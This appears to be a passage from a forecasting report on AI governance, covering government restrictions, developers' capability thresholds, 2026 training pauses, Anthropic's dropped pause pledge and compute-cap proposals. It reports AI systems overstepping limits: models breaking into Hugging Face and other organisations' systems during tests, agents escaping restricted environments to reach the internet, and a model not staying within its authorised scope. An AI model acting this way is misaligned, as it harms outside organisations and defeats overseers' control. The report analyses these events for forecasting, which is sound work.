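The American sequence suggests five things to examine before a model crosses a capability threshold. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) say governments similarly need to know well in advance who will act and with what authority. They doubt that anyone can predict which AI crisis will come, and would rather prepare for many. But it is much easier to find out what powers a government holds today than to predict the next crisis.

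1. **Standing powers.** List every legal power that already reaches the model or its developer, including powers written for other purposes. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively judged that governments could improvise several responses to AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, but were less ready for a loss of control over AI. They had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.
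2. **Sole deciders.** For each power, count the people who must agree. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing (an illustrative figure), one decider gives 80% and four give 0.8^4, or 41%.
3. **Visible harm.** Ask whether officials will see damage, or a demonstration that convinces them damage is near. A high test score is weaker evidence.
4. **Organised opposition.** Identify who would object, whether the decision-maker listens to them, and whether they would hear of the measure in time.
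5. **Time to reversal.** Estimate how long the measure would last. If a government adopts a nineteen-day measure at a random time in a 90-day quarter, it has about a 21% chance of being in force on any given day. A 30% chance of adoption then becomes a 6% chance of finding the measure in force on the resolution date.

A procedure drawn from the June directive will fit that directive, so a better test is an advance that governments did not restrict. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, and limited access to it because of biosecurity concerns. No government appears to have responded specifically to the model, and the order that Trump signed in June sets a threshold only for cyber capability.

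| Step | Fable 5, June | GPT-Rosalind, April |
|---|---|---|
| Standing powers | Export-control letter | The same kind of letter, in principle |
| Sole deciders | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Visible harm | A jailbreak report that officials took seriously | None publicly known |
| Organised opposition | No time to act before the directive | No proposed measure to oppose |
| Time to reversal | Under three weeks | Probably short for a letter |
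| Government response | Binding restriction | None publicly known |

Most of the answers are the same, so visible harm explains most of the difference. That supports the third step, but the five steps leave out whether the developer has already done what the government might demand. OpenAI had already limited access itself, which gave officials less reason to intervene. A forecaster should consider such restrictions under the third step, because they make harm less likely.

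A more recent case lies between these two. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI backed the push for stronger protection, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agencies announced no restriction on the models or their developers. The procedure gives the right answer so far, since officials denied immediate harm and the companies were cooperating, but only a few days have passed, which is too soon to rule out a stronger response.

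Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an overall forecast. For illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that officials see convincing evidence of harm in the month after a major release of a model with strong cyber capabilities. If they do, suppose there is a 50% chance that they want a binding restriction, an 80% chance that the sole decider agrees and a 90% chance that opponents fail to stop it in time. The chance of a restriction is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 11%. With a 3% chance of convincing evidence, which might have been a reasonable estimate for GPT-Rosalind, it falls to about 1%.

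A forecaster who put the chance at 11% would still have expected no directive in June. But the chance of at least one restriction grows with the number of releases. According to one tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases in 2026 is 49 days, or about seven releases a year. If each release independently had an 11% chance of leading to a binding restriction, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.89^7, or about 56%.

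The task force is considering a general duty to report AI incidents, and the same steps give this a much lower probability. The task force can only recommend the duty. Covering every frontier developer would probably require a statute or a formal regulation, which many people could delay. Sacks is part of the discussions, and a statute would be hard to undo. Visible harm is the only factor that clearly makes the duty more likely. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that such a duty is in force by the end of June 2027, and a 40% chance that officials demand a report from a single company after another serious incident (both figures are illustrative).

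## How AI developers respond to their own thresholds

OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind without any publicly known government request. Developers usually have the first chance to respond to a dangerous capability because they see the test results first. Each company judges its own models and can amend its own framework, so a forecaster has to predict how the company will act as well as read the framework.

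### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels: High, for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, for models that could open "unprecedented new pathways". Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

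Astra went through this process in August 2026. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion the next day and said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

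A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof. If evaluators see a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that acts unless the chance is below 5% would treat the threshold as crossed, while one that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would do nothing. (These percentages are illustrative, and the frameworks do not give any.) Safeguards can therefore start well before anyone confirms a crossing. OpenAI did not state that Astra met the Critical definition until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), 25 days after the precautions began. A forecasting question on whether OpenAI would designate a Critical model by the end of August would have resolved no, although the company was already acting as if it had one.

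Few people take part in these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The company still decides whether to train or release a model.

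Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". The company sets an alert threshold for its tests somewhat below each level, to allow time to prepare before a model reaches that level. A corporate governance body must then judge the safeguards adequate before general release.

All three developers have left themselves room to respond to competitors.

| Developer and text | What the company must do | What a competitor's conduct can change |
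|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Put safeguards in place before deploying a High model, and during development of a Critical one | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Apply security and deployment safeguards at each critical capability level | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

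OpenAI promised that if it used its competitor clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions make a forecasting question about the clause fairly easy to resolve. Anthropic's clause is harder to use in such a question because it depends on the company's own estimate of its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the subject in an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". None of the three companies appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to release a particular model.

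### Five crossings and what followed

The table covers the best-known cases in which a developer announced that a model had, or might have, reached a dangerous level of ability. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it up.

| Date | Model and level | What the company did | Type of response |
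|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, as a precaution | Released it with filters against help with weapons and with tighter security | Release with safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology, as a precaution | Released it with safeguards against biological misuse | Release with safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber, as a precaution | Released it and piloted a trusted-access scheme for cyber work | Release with safeguards |
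| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, exceptional cyber ability | Gave it to about 50 partners and withheld it from the public | Restricted access |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | Paused some internal work, then limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers | Restricted access after a partial halt |

Mythos Preview is the least certain entry. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but treated cyberattacks only as an area to study. A forecaster waiting for a formal declaration could therefore have missed this case.

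The hypothesis that crossings lead to restricted release and seldom to a halt is about half right. No company abandoned a model after a crossing, and OpenAI was the only one to stop any work on a model, Astra. But in three of the five cases, the developer released the model to the public as usual, with extra safeguards. Developers restricted access in the other two, where the models had the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited some of Astra's features, whereas Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public.

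The frameworks help explain why halts are rare. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. A company that prepares its safeguards in advance can meet such conditions on the day it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

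Restrictions can also be temporary, since Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos, only about two months after it withheld Mythos Preview.

Companies also rewrote their rules around the time a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards. The new version no longer required the security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. When a model reached the Critical level, the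 company had to design its response while revising the framework.

Anthropic's rewrite made the standard easier to meet, while OpenAI announced that it would extend its safeguards to training as well as deployment. A forecaster should assign a substantial probability to a company changing its policy around the time it crosses a threshold, but not assume that the change will weaken the policy. Anthropic also revises its policy so often that some revisions would fall close to a crossing by chance.

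The table has only five cases, from two companies. It includes only crossings that a developer announced, so it omits any that a company missed or chose not to declare. It also counts only the first model at each level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was later assessed as High in cyber too, and the company released it. For a forecast about a routine successor, it is better to count every such model, which would raise the share of public releases.

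### The pauses of July to November 2026

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed work at least eight times. Several of these pauses and delays involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards.

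| Company and start | Trigger | Scope | Length and resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face breach | Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | A limited route returned "fairly quickly", and other work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI, July or August | The breach and the evidence on Astra | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
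| OpenAI, July or August | The breach and the evidence on Astra | Largest planned frontier RL run | On hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra possibly Critical in cyber | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Each workload resumed once it met the standard |
| Anthropic, summer | Models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber tests | Several weeks |
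| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days, resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for alignment and security, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to resume in January |

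OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer measures in most detail. The company's phrase "temporarily slowed" is more accurate than calling the measures a general halt, because smaller training runs and safety research continued. Its new monitoring system also adds a lasting computational overhead, equal to roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. If the system raises its most serious alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule makes small, automatic pauses part of daily work, and outsiders will probably never hear of most of them.

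The September pause was broader. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

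NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind this pause to 2 September, which is probably an error. Earlier press reports gave 20 September, which is also when an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have started.

OpenAI disclosed the resumption only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A forecaster who relied on announcements would have thought the pause lasted 33 days, three times its real length. OpenAI also disclosed its two-week RL pause after it was over. A forecasting question about a pause should therefore resolve according to the date work stopped or restarted, and stay open for at least a month after that date to allow for late disclosure.

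Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, after it had begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that the delay may last longer if the safety work falls short. Anthropic had also postponed some model launches and the full internal use of an advanced model.

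A longer delay came years earlier, before Anthropic had a framework or much business to lose. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe.

Even if one company does pause, the forecast date for when any company first reaches a given capability level may change little. Suppose one company would reach a milestone on 1 March and its nearest competitor on 1 April. Whether the first company pauses for six weeks or two months, the milestone arrives on 1 April, a month later than it would have without the pause. Only a pause that affects both companies would delay it further.

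### Incidents compared with thresholds

Incidents alone triggered three of the eight measures in the table. Two followed from both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, one from the Astra threshold alone, and two from neither incidents nor thresholds. This suggests that incidents cause more pauses than thresholds do, but it does not show that a given incident is more likely to cause a pause than a given threshold, because there may have been more incidents.

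A fairer comparison is between the shares of threshold crossings and incidents that led to a pause. One of the five crossings did, as did three of the four widely reported incidents in the summer and autumn: the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's intrusions into outside systems and OpenAI's September escape. Anthropic apparently did not announce a separate pause after the fourth, the visa-application incident. If crossings and incidents were equally likely to cause a pause, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in this direction about one time in six. The evidence therefore weakly favours the hypothesis that incidents are more likely than crossings to cause a pause.

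The three-in-four figure also depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each notice counted as an incident, pauses would have followed only a few percent of incidents. The figure applies only to events serious enough to make national news, and some of those made the news partly because a company paused.

The dates also complicate the comparison. The four crossings before July 2026 led to no known pause, and the only crossing that did lead to one, Astra's, came weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the breach and the crossing together had made its security work more urgent. Without the breach, the company might have only added safeguards, as it did for earlier models. But Astra might have led to a pause anyway, because it was the first model at a level where the framework requires safeguards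 during development.

Incidents may have more effect than thresholds because they are harder to prepare for. A company chooses its own thresholds and can watch its test scores approach them, whereas an incident shows that safeguards already in use have failed. The company may not know how many other systems have the same weakness, and stopping gives it time to find out.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

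Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment after 29 months. In the terms used for laws, this was a reconsideration.

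*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives two reasons for the change. The main one is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The other reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to be honest about whether a model had crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company into very costly safeguards or a pause.

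Critics replied that the original promise had been unconditional, and that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that in 2023. They argued that a promise a company withdraws when it becomes burdensome was never much use to anyone who relied on it. The objection is especially strong for forecasters, because a commitment is most informative when the company would prefer to do something else.

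Anthropic paused some work in the summer, within about six months of dropping the pledge, and delayed pretraining in November. This contradicts the simplest version of the criticism, which was that the company would stop slowing down once the pledge was gone. There is no comparable public record of Anthropic pausing training while the pledge was in force. In 2025 it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them, so the pledge was never really tested.

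But critics were right that outsiders would find it harder to predict or check what the company did. The November delay was based on a standard that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require. Anthropic also chose the delay's length, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the delay and other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is some reassurance but doesn't replace an outside check.

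Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about the summer pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Amodei (2026) makes a more basic promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts this promise and sees no explanation of how the company would recognise that point or why it would then act.

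The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument from competition, at least for short pauses. The company had said it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, but it did slow down alone nine months later. This is less of a contradiction because the six-week delay was shorter than the gap of a few months that Amodei describes, and OpenAI had already lost time to its own pauses that autumn. A company may be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, but not all of it. If so, the length of a pause should depend partly on how far ahead the company thinks it is.

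The argument about incentives has mixed support. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though doing so brought burdensome duties, so the incentive to stay silent does not always prevent a declaration. But OpenAI had left the details of those duties open, so it could decide how burdensome they would be. Anthropic could not do this as easily under its old pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI now want rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier"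 before using it in research to improve later models. Because Anthropic decides which models qualify, a forecasting question about this promise should name the model or specify who decides whether a model qualifies.

### Rates for the next forecast

Small samples produce misleading shares such as 0% and 100%. A simple correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

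estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

If all five models in the table of crossings reached some users within three months, the estimated probability that the next one will too is 6/7, or 86%.

| Event | Record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives some outside users the model within three months of a crossing | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| It withholds the model or its most dangerous abilities from the public at first | 2 of 5 | 43% |
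| It pauses some training or internal work because of the crossing | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| A widely reported incident leads the developer to pause some work | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| A pause of training or testing ends within two months | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The last row includes only the four pauses with a known end, so it omits those that may last longer. All these estimates need adjusting to the case. The estimate for restricted access should be well above 43% for a model with exceptional cyber abilities, since developers restricted both Mythos Preview and Astra. If the model is a successor at a level the company has already handled, the estimate should be much lower than 43%.

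The estimated chance of a new pause depends heavily on the period counted. OpenAI's July and August measures were closely linked, so the eight entries amount to about five separate episodes. Five episodes at two companies over the 19 months from May 2025 to November 2026 give a rate of 5/38, or 0.13 per company per month. At that rate, each company has a chance of 1 − exp(−0.13 × 3), or about 33%, of starting another pause or delay within three months. Counting only from July 2026 raises the rate to 0.5 a month and the chance to 78%. The 78% figure overstates the risk because its count starts with the first pause, while the 33% figure may understate it because it includes a year when models were less capable of causing incidents. About 50% seems reasonable for early 2027.

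Company frameworks change faster than laws. Anthropic revised its policy six times between September 2023 and July 2026. That is 2.2 times a year, which implies an 88% chance of at least one revision in any given year. The AI laws and regulations examined earlier were revised at a rate of 0.57 a year, counting only up to each one's first revision. Most of Anthropic's revisions were minor, but at least two loosened a commitment: the security change of May 2025 and the removal of the pause pledge. This implies about a 51% chance of at least one such change in any given year, though an estimate based on two cases could easily be wrong by half.

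The next test is whether Anthropic begins pretraining its next model in January 2027, as planned. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it starts by 31 January and, if it does, a 50% chance that it publicly confirms it by then. A forecaster should then give 35% to a question that requires public confirmation by that date, even though they think the delay will probably be over.

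## Whether a cap on AI compute would be adopted and would last

Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to Anthropic, and the company can end it at any time. A compute cap would bind competing developers at the same time, and ideally someone other than the developers would enforce it. Proposals differ in what they limit and who has to agree, so a forecaster needs to know which cap a question is about.

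### Three proposals

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

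These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. At the same illustrative speed as before, 10^15 operations per second, a hundred chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months, and a single chip would reach 10^22 in the same time. The coalition would therefore have to know where almost all AI chips are. It would use supply-chain records, power-consumption data, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers to search for existing chips. It would then track new chips as they are made and monitor what all of the chips run. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier.

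*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, which the group presents as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish their research, and each country regulates its own companies while the others check that it does. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that countries would limit compute growth to one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade", in which governments fix a total and permit holders can trade their permits. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

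Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a smaller measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would limit the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for this, including 2% that serves customers in ways that feed back into training. A cap would move most of that compute to serving customers and to safety research. Each company would log its computing jobs, classify them and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

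Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put Plan A or a MIRI-style agreement in place.

The plan's cap depends on companies sorting jobs honestly, but a company could mislabel capability research or run it on somebody else's chips. In a longer version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported using the 15% allowed by the cap might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more.

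The percentage is also unsettled. In July, Kokotajlo suggested leaving 20% of compute for research and development. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave example minimums of 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. A forecasting question about "the compute cap that the AI Futures Project proposed" could therefore refer to any of three numbers, with different definitions of what counts.

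### The 48% estimate as a yearly rate

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual Plan A authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Friedman is a critic of the plan and a second-hand source for both figures. Anyone who relies on the 48% should check the project's "Deal Decline" supplement for what "seriously impaired" means, because the probability of formal withdrawal alone would be lower.

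The adoption estimate is less firm than its range suggests. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is broader than Plan A itself. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo had also changed his mind about the odds of adoption by the time he discussed the plan on a podcast.

If "happening" means that the two governments sign the deal, multiplying the adoption figure by 52% gives the chance that they sign it and it is still working ten years later, which is between about 2% and 8%. If "happening" means carrying the plan through to 2040, the adoption figure already includes the risk of failure, and multiplying by 52% would count the same failures twice.

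The ten-year figure can be converted to a constant hazard rate with the formula used earlier for laws. A 48% chance of failure leaves a 52% chance of survival, so

exp(−10h) = 0.52, which gives h = 0.065 a year

At a failure rate of 0.065 per year, the deal has about an 18% chance of failing within three years (1 − exp(−0.065 × 3)). The risk would be the same if the deal faced one serious crisis a year, each with about a one-in-sixteen chance of ending it.

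But the risk probably varies from year to year. An agreement might be weakest at the start, when inspectors are using untested equipment. Friedman says the project's own assessment lists core work on verification as not started or not on track. For a deal signed in 2029, the risk might also rise when new American presidential terms begin in January 2033 and January 2037, since both reversals in the record of AI rules followed a change of president.

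The temptation to leave a deal could also grow. Kokotajlo points out that computing power keeps accumulating while a deal holds, so countries that abandoned it might race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. Under Plan A, the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed if it broke down. That would reduce the reward for leaving, if governments believed anyone would carry out the threat. But a deal that had survived several inspections and one change of president would deserve more confidence than a new one.

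Several patterns of risk are compatible with the same 48%. The yearly rates in the lower two rows are illustrative.

| Pattern | Yearly rate, years 1–3 | Yearly rate, years 4–10 | Failure within three years | Failure within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.065 | 0.065 | 18% | 48% |
| Fragile at first | 0.12 | 0.042 | 30% | 48% |
| Under growing strain | 0.03 | 0.081 | 9% | 48% |

The three-year forecast can therefore be anywhere from 9% to 30% and still be consistent with the ten-year estimate of 48%. Anyone who needs the shorter forecast has to judge when the pressure would come, because the ten-year estimate doesn't show its timing.

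### Separate odds for adoption and survival

The MIRI and Plan A proposals need at least two rival governments to agree, and both are meant to extend to other countries with AI programmes or chip factories. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. The US–China dialogue is still far from putting inspectors in data centres.

The US government alone, or even one willing company, could adopt a cap on shares. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. September's accord includes a promise of audits but no limit on compute, so it would make a cap easier to check but wouldn't make companies accept one. The Metaculus forecast of about 40% for US restrictions on compute capacity before 2050 isn't much help here, since a company under a 15% cap could still own as many chips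 as it liked.

The table combines the two steps. The 82% comes from the constant rate for Plan A, and the 64% comes from the rate of 0.15 reversals a year found earlier among AI rules. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Measure | Adopted by the end of 2030 | In force three years later, if adopted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Plan A or a close variant | 5% | 82% | 4% |
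| Binding US cap on the share of compute for capabilities | 10% | 64% | 6% |

The measures least likely to be adopted are also the most likely to last. Governments would probably accept inspections by a rival only if something had badly frightened them, and that fear would also help keep the agreement in force. A cap that is easier to pass can be adopted with less support. The fear could still fade, as officials' concern about Anthropic's models apparently did within three weeks.

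### A fixed cap becomes looser every year

Even if nobody repeals or breaks a cap on FLOP, better algorithms loosen it, as they do any fixed compute threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves after three years what took 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. To hold capability at its original level, governments would have to cut the cap every year:

| Time since adoption | Cap that holds capability constant | What an unchanged cap of 10^26 is worth in original FLOP |
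|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that range from 3 to 60 times a year, so threefold is at the low end. At 60 times a year, the cap would have to fall below 5 × 10^20 FLOP within three years. No inspectorate could enforce such a cap, because a single chip at the illustrative speed could reach it in under six days.

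Each cut would reopen the argument about whether the cap is worthwhile, and companies that had planned around the old limit would have reason to resist. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let governments change its thresholds after it takes effect. It would also keep the number of decision-makers small, since its executive council would start with only the United States and China. If each country had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to each yearly cut (an illustrative figure), each cut would have an 81% chance of passing. The chance that the first three cuts all passed on time would be 53%, and the chance that the first ten did would be 12%.

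When the council can't agree, the old cap stays in place and permits more capable models every year. Deadlock therefore loosens the cap, whereas it makes the US debt ceiling bind more tightly until Congress raises or suspends it. A question on whether the cap is "in force" would still resolve yes, so forecasters also need to ask whether governments lowered it on schedule, or how capable a model developers could lawfully train.

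Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the minimum shares for customers and safety. If the law made that adjustment automatic, fewer votes would be needed, and a cut would take effect unless politicians acted to stop it. Companies would then have more reason to influence the tests, which is partly why the proposal includes private benchmarks.

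The MIRI draft instead addresses the cause by restricting research on better algorithms. If that slowed efficiency gains to 1.3 times a year (again illustrative), a cap of 10^26 would need to fall only to about 4.6 × 10^25 after three years. The council would face much less pressure to lower the cap, but governments would have to police what researchers work on as well as what chips run. Barnett expects this to involve interviewing researchers, and notes that people could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A FLOP cap would probably need frequent cuts without research limits, but including them would probably make it harder to adopt.

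### How much delay slower compute growth would buy

A forecast of AI capabilities also needs an estimate of how much a cap would delay them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has the most explicit model, though it studies a slowdown caused by limited spending, not by law. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

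In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Efficiency in turn improves with the compute that developers spend on experiments. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that

future growth in horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in horizon / past growth in compute)

If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. Getting from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That takes a little over four years at the old pace and more than eight and a half at the new one. A cap adopted later delays any given milestone by less. If the slowdown starts only when models can already do sixteen-hour tasks, 3.4 doublings remain, and the delay shrinks from a little over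 four years to about two.

Whitfill and colleagues based their main projection on OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate would then continue. They project that AI will be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth has slowed.

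The seven years depend on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Many people who worry about AI would reject this assumption. It rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and improve their successors ever faster without more chips. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is right, a slowdown in compute alone would delay the milestone by less.

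Whitfill and colleagues found suggestive evidence for the model, though they do not consider their test decisive. They compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but somewhat more slowly among the largest models.

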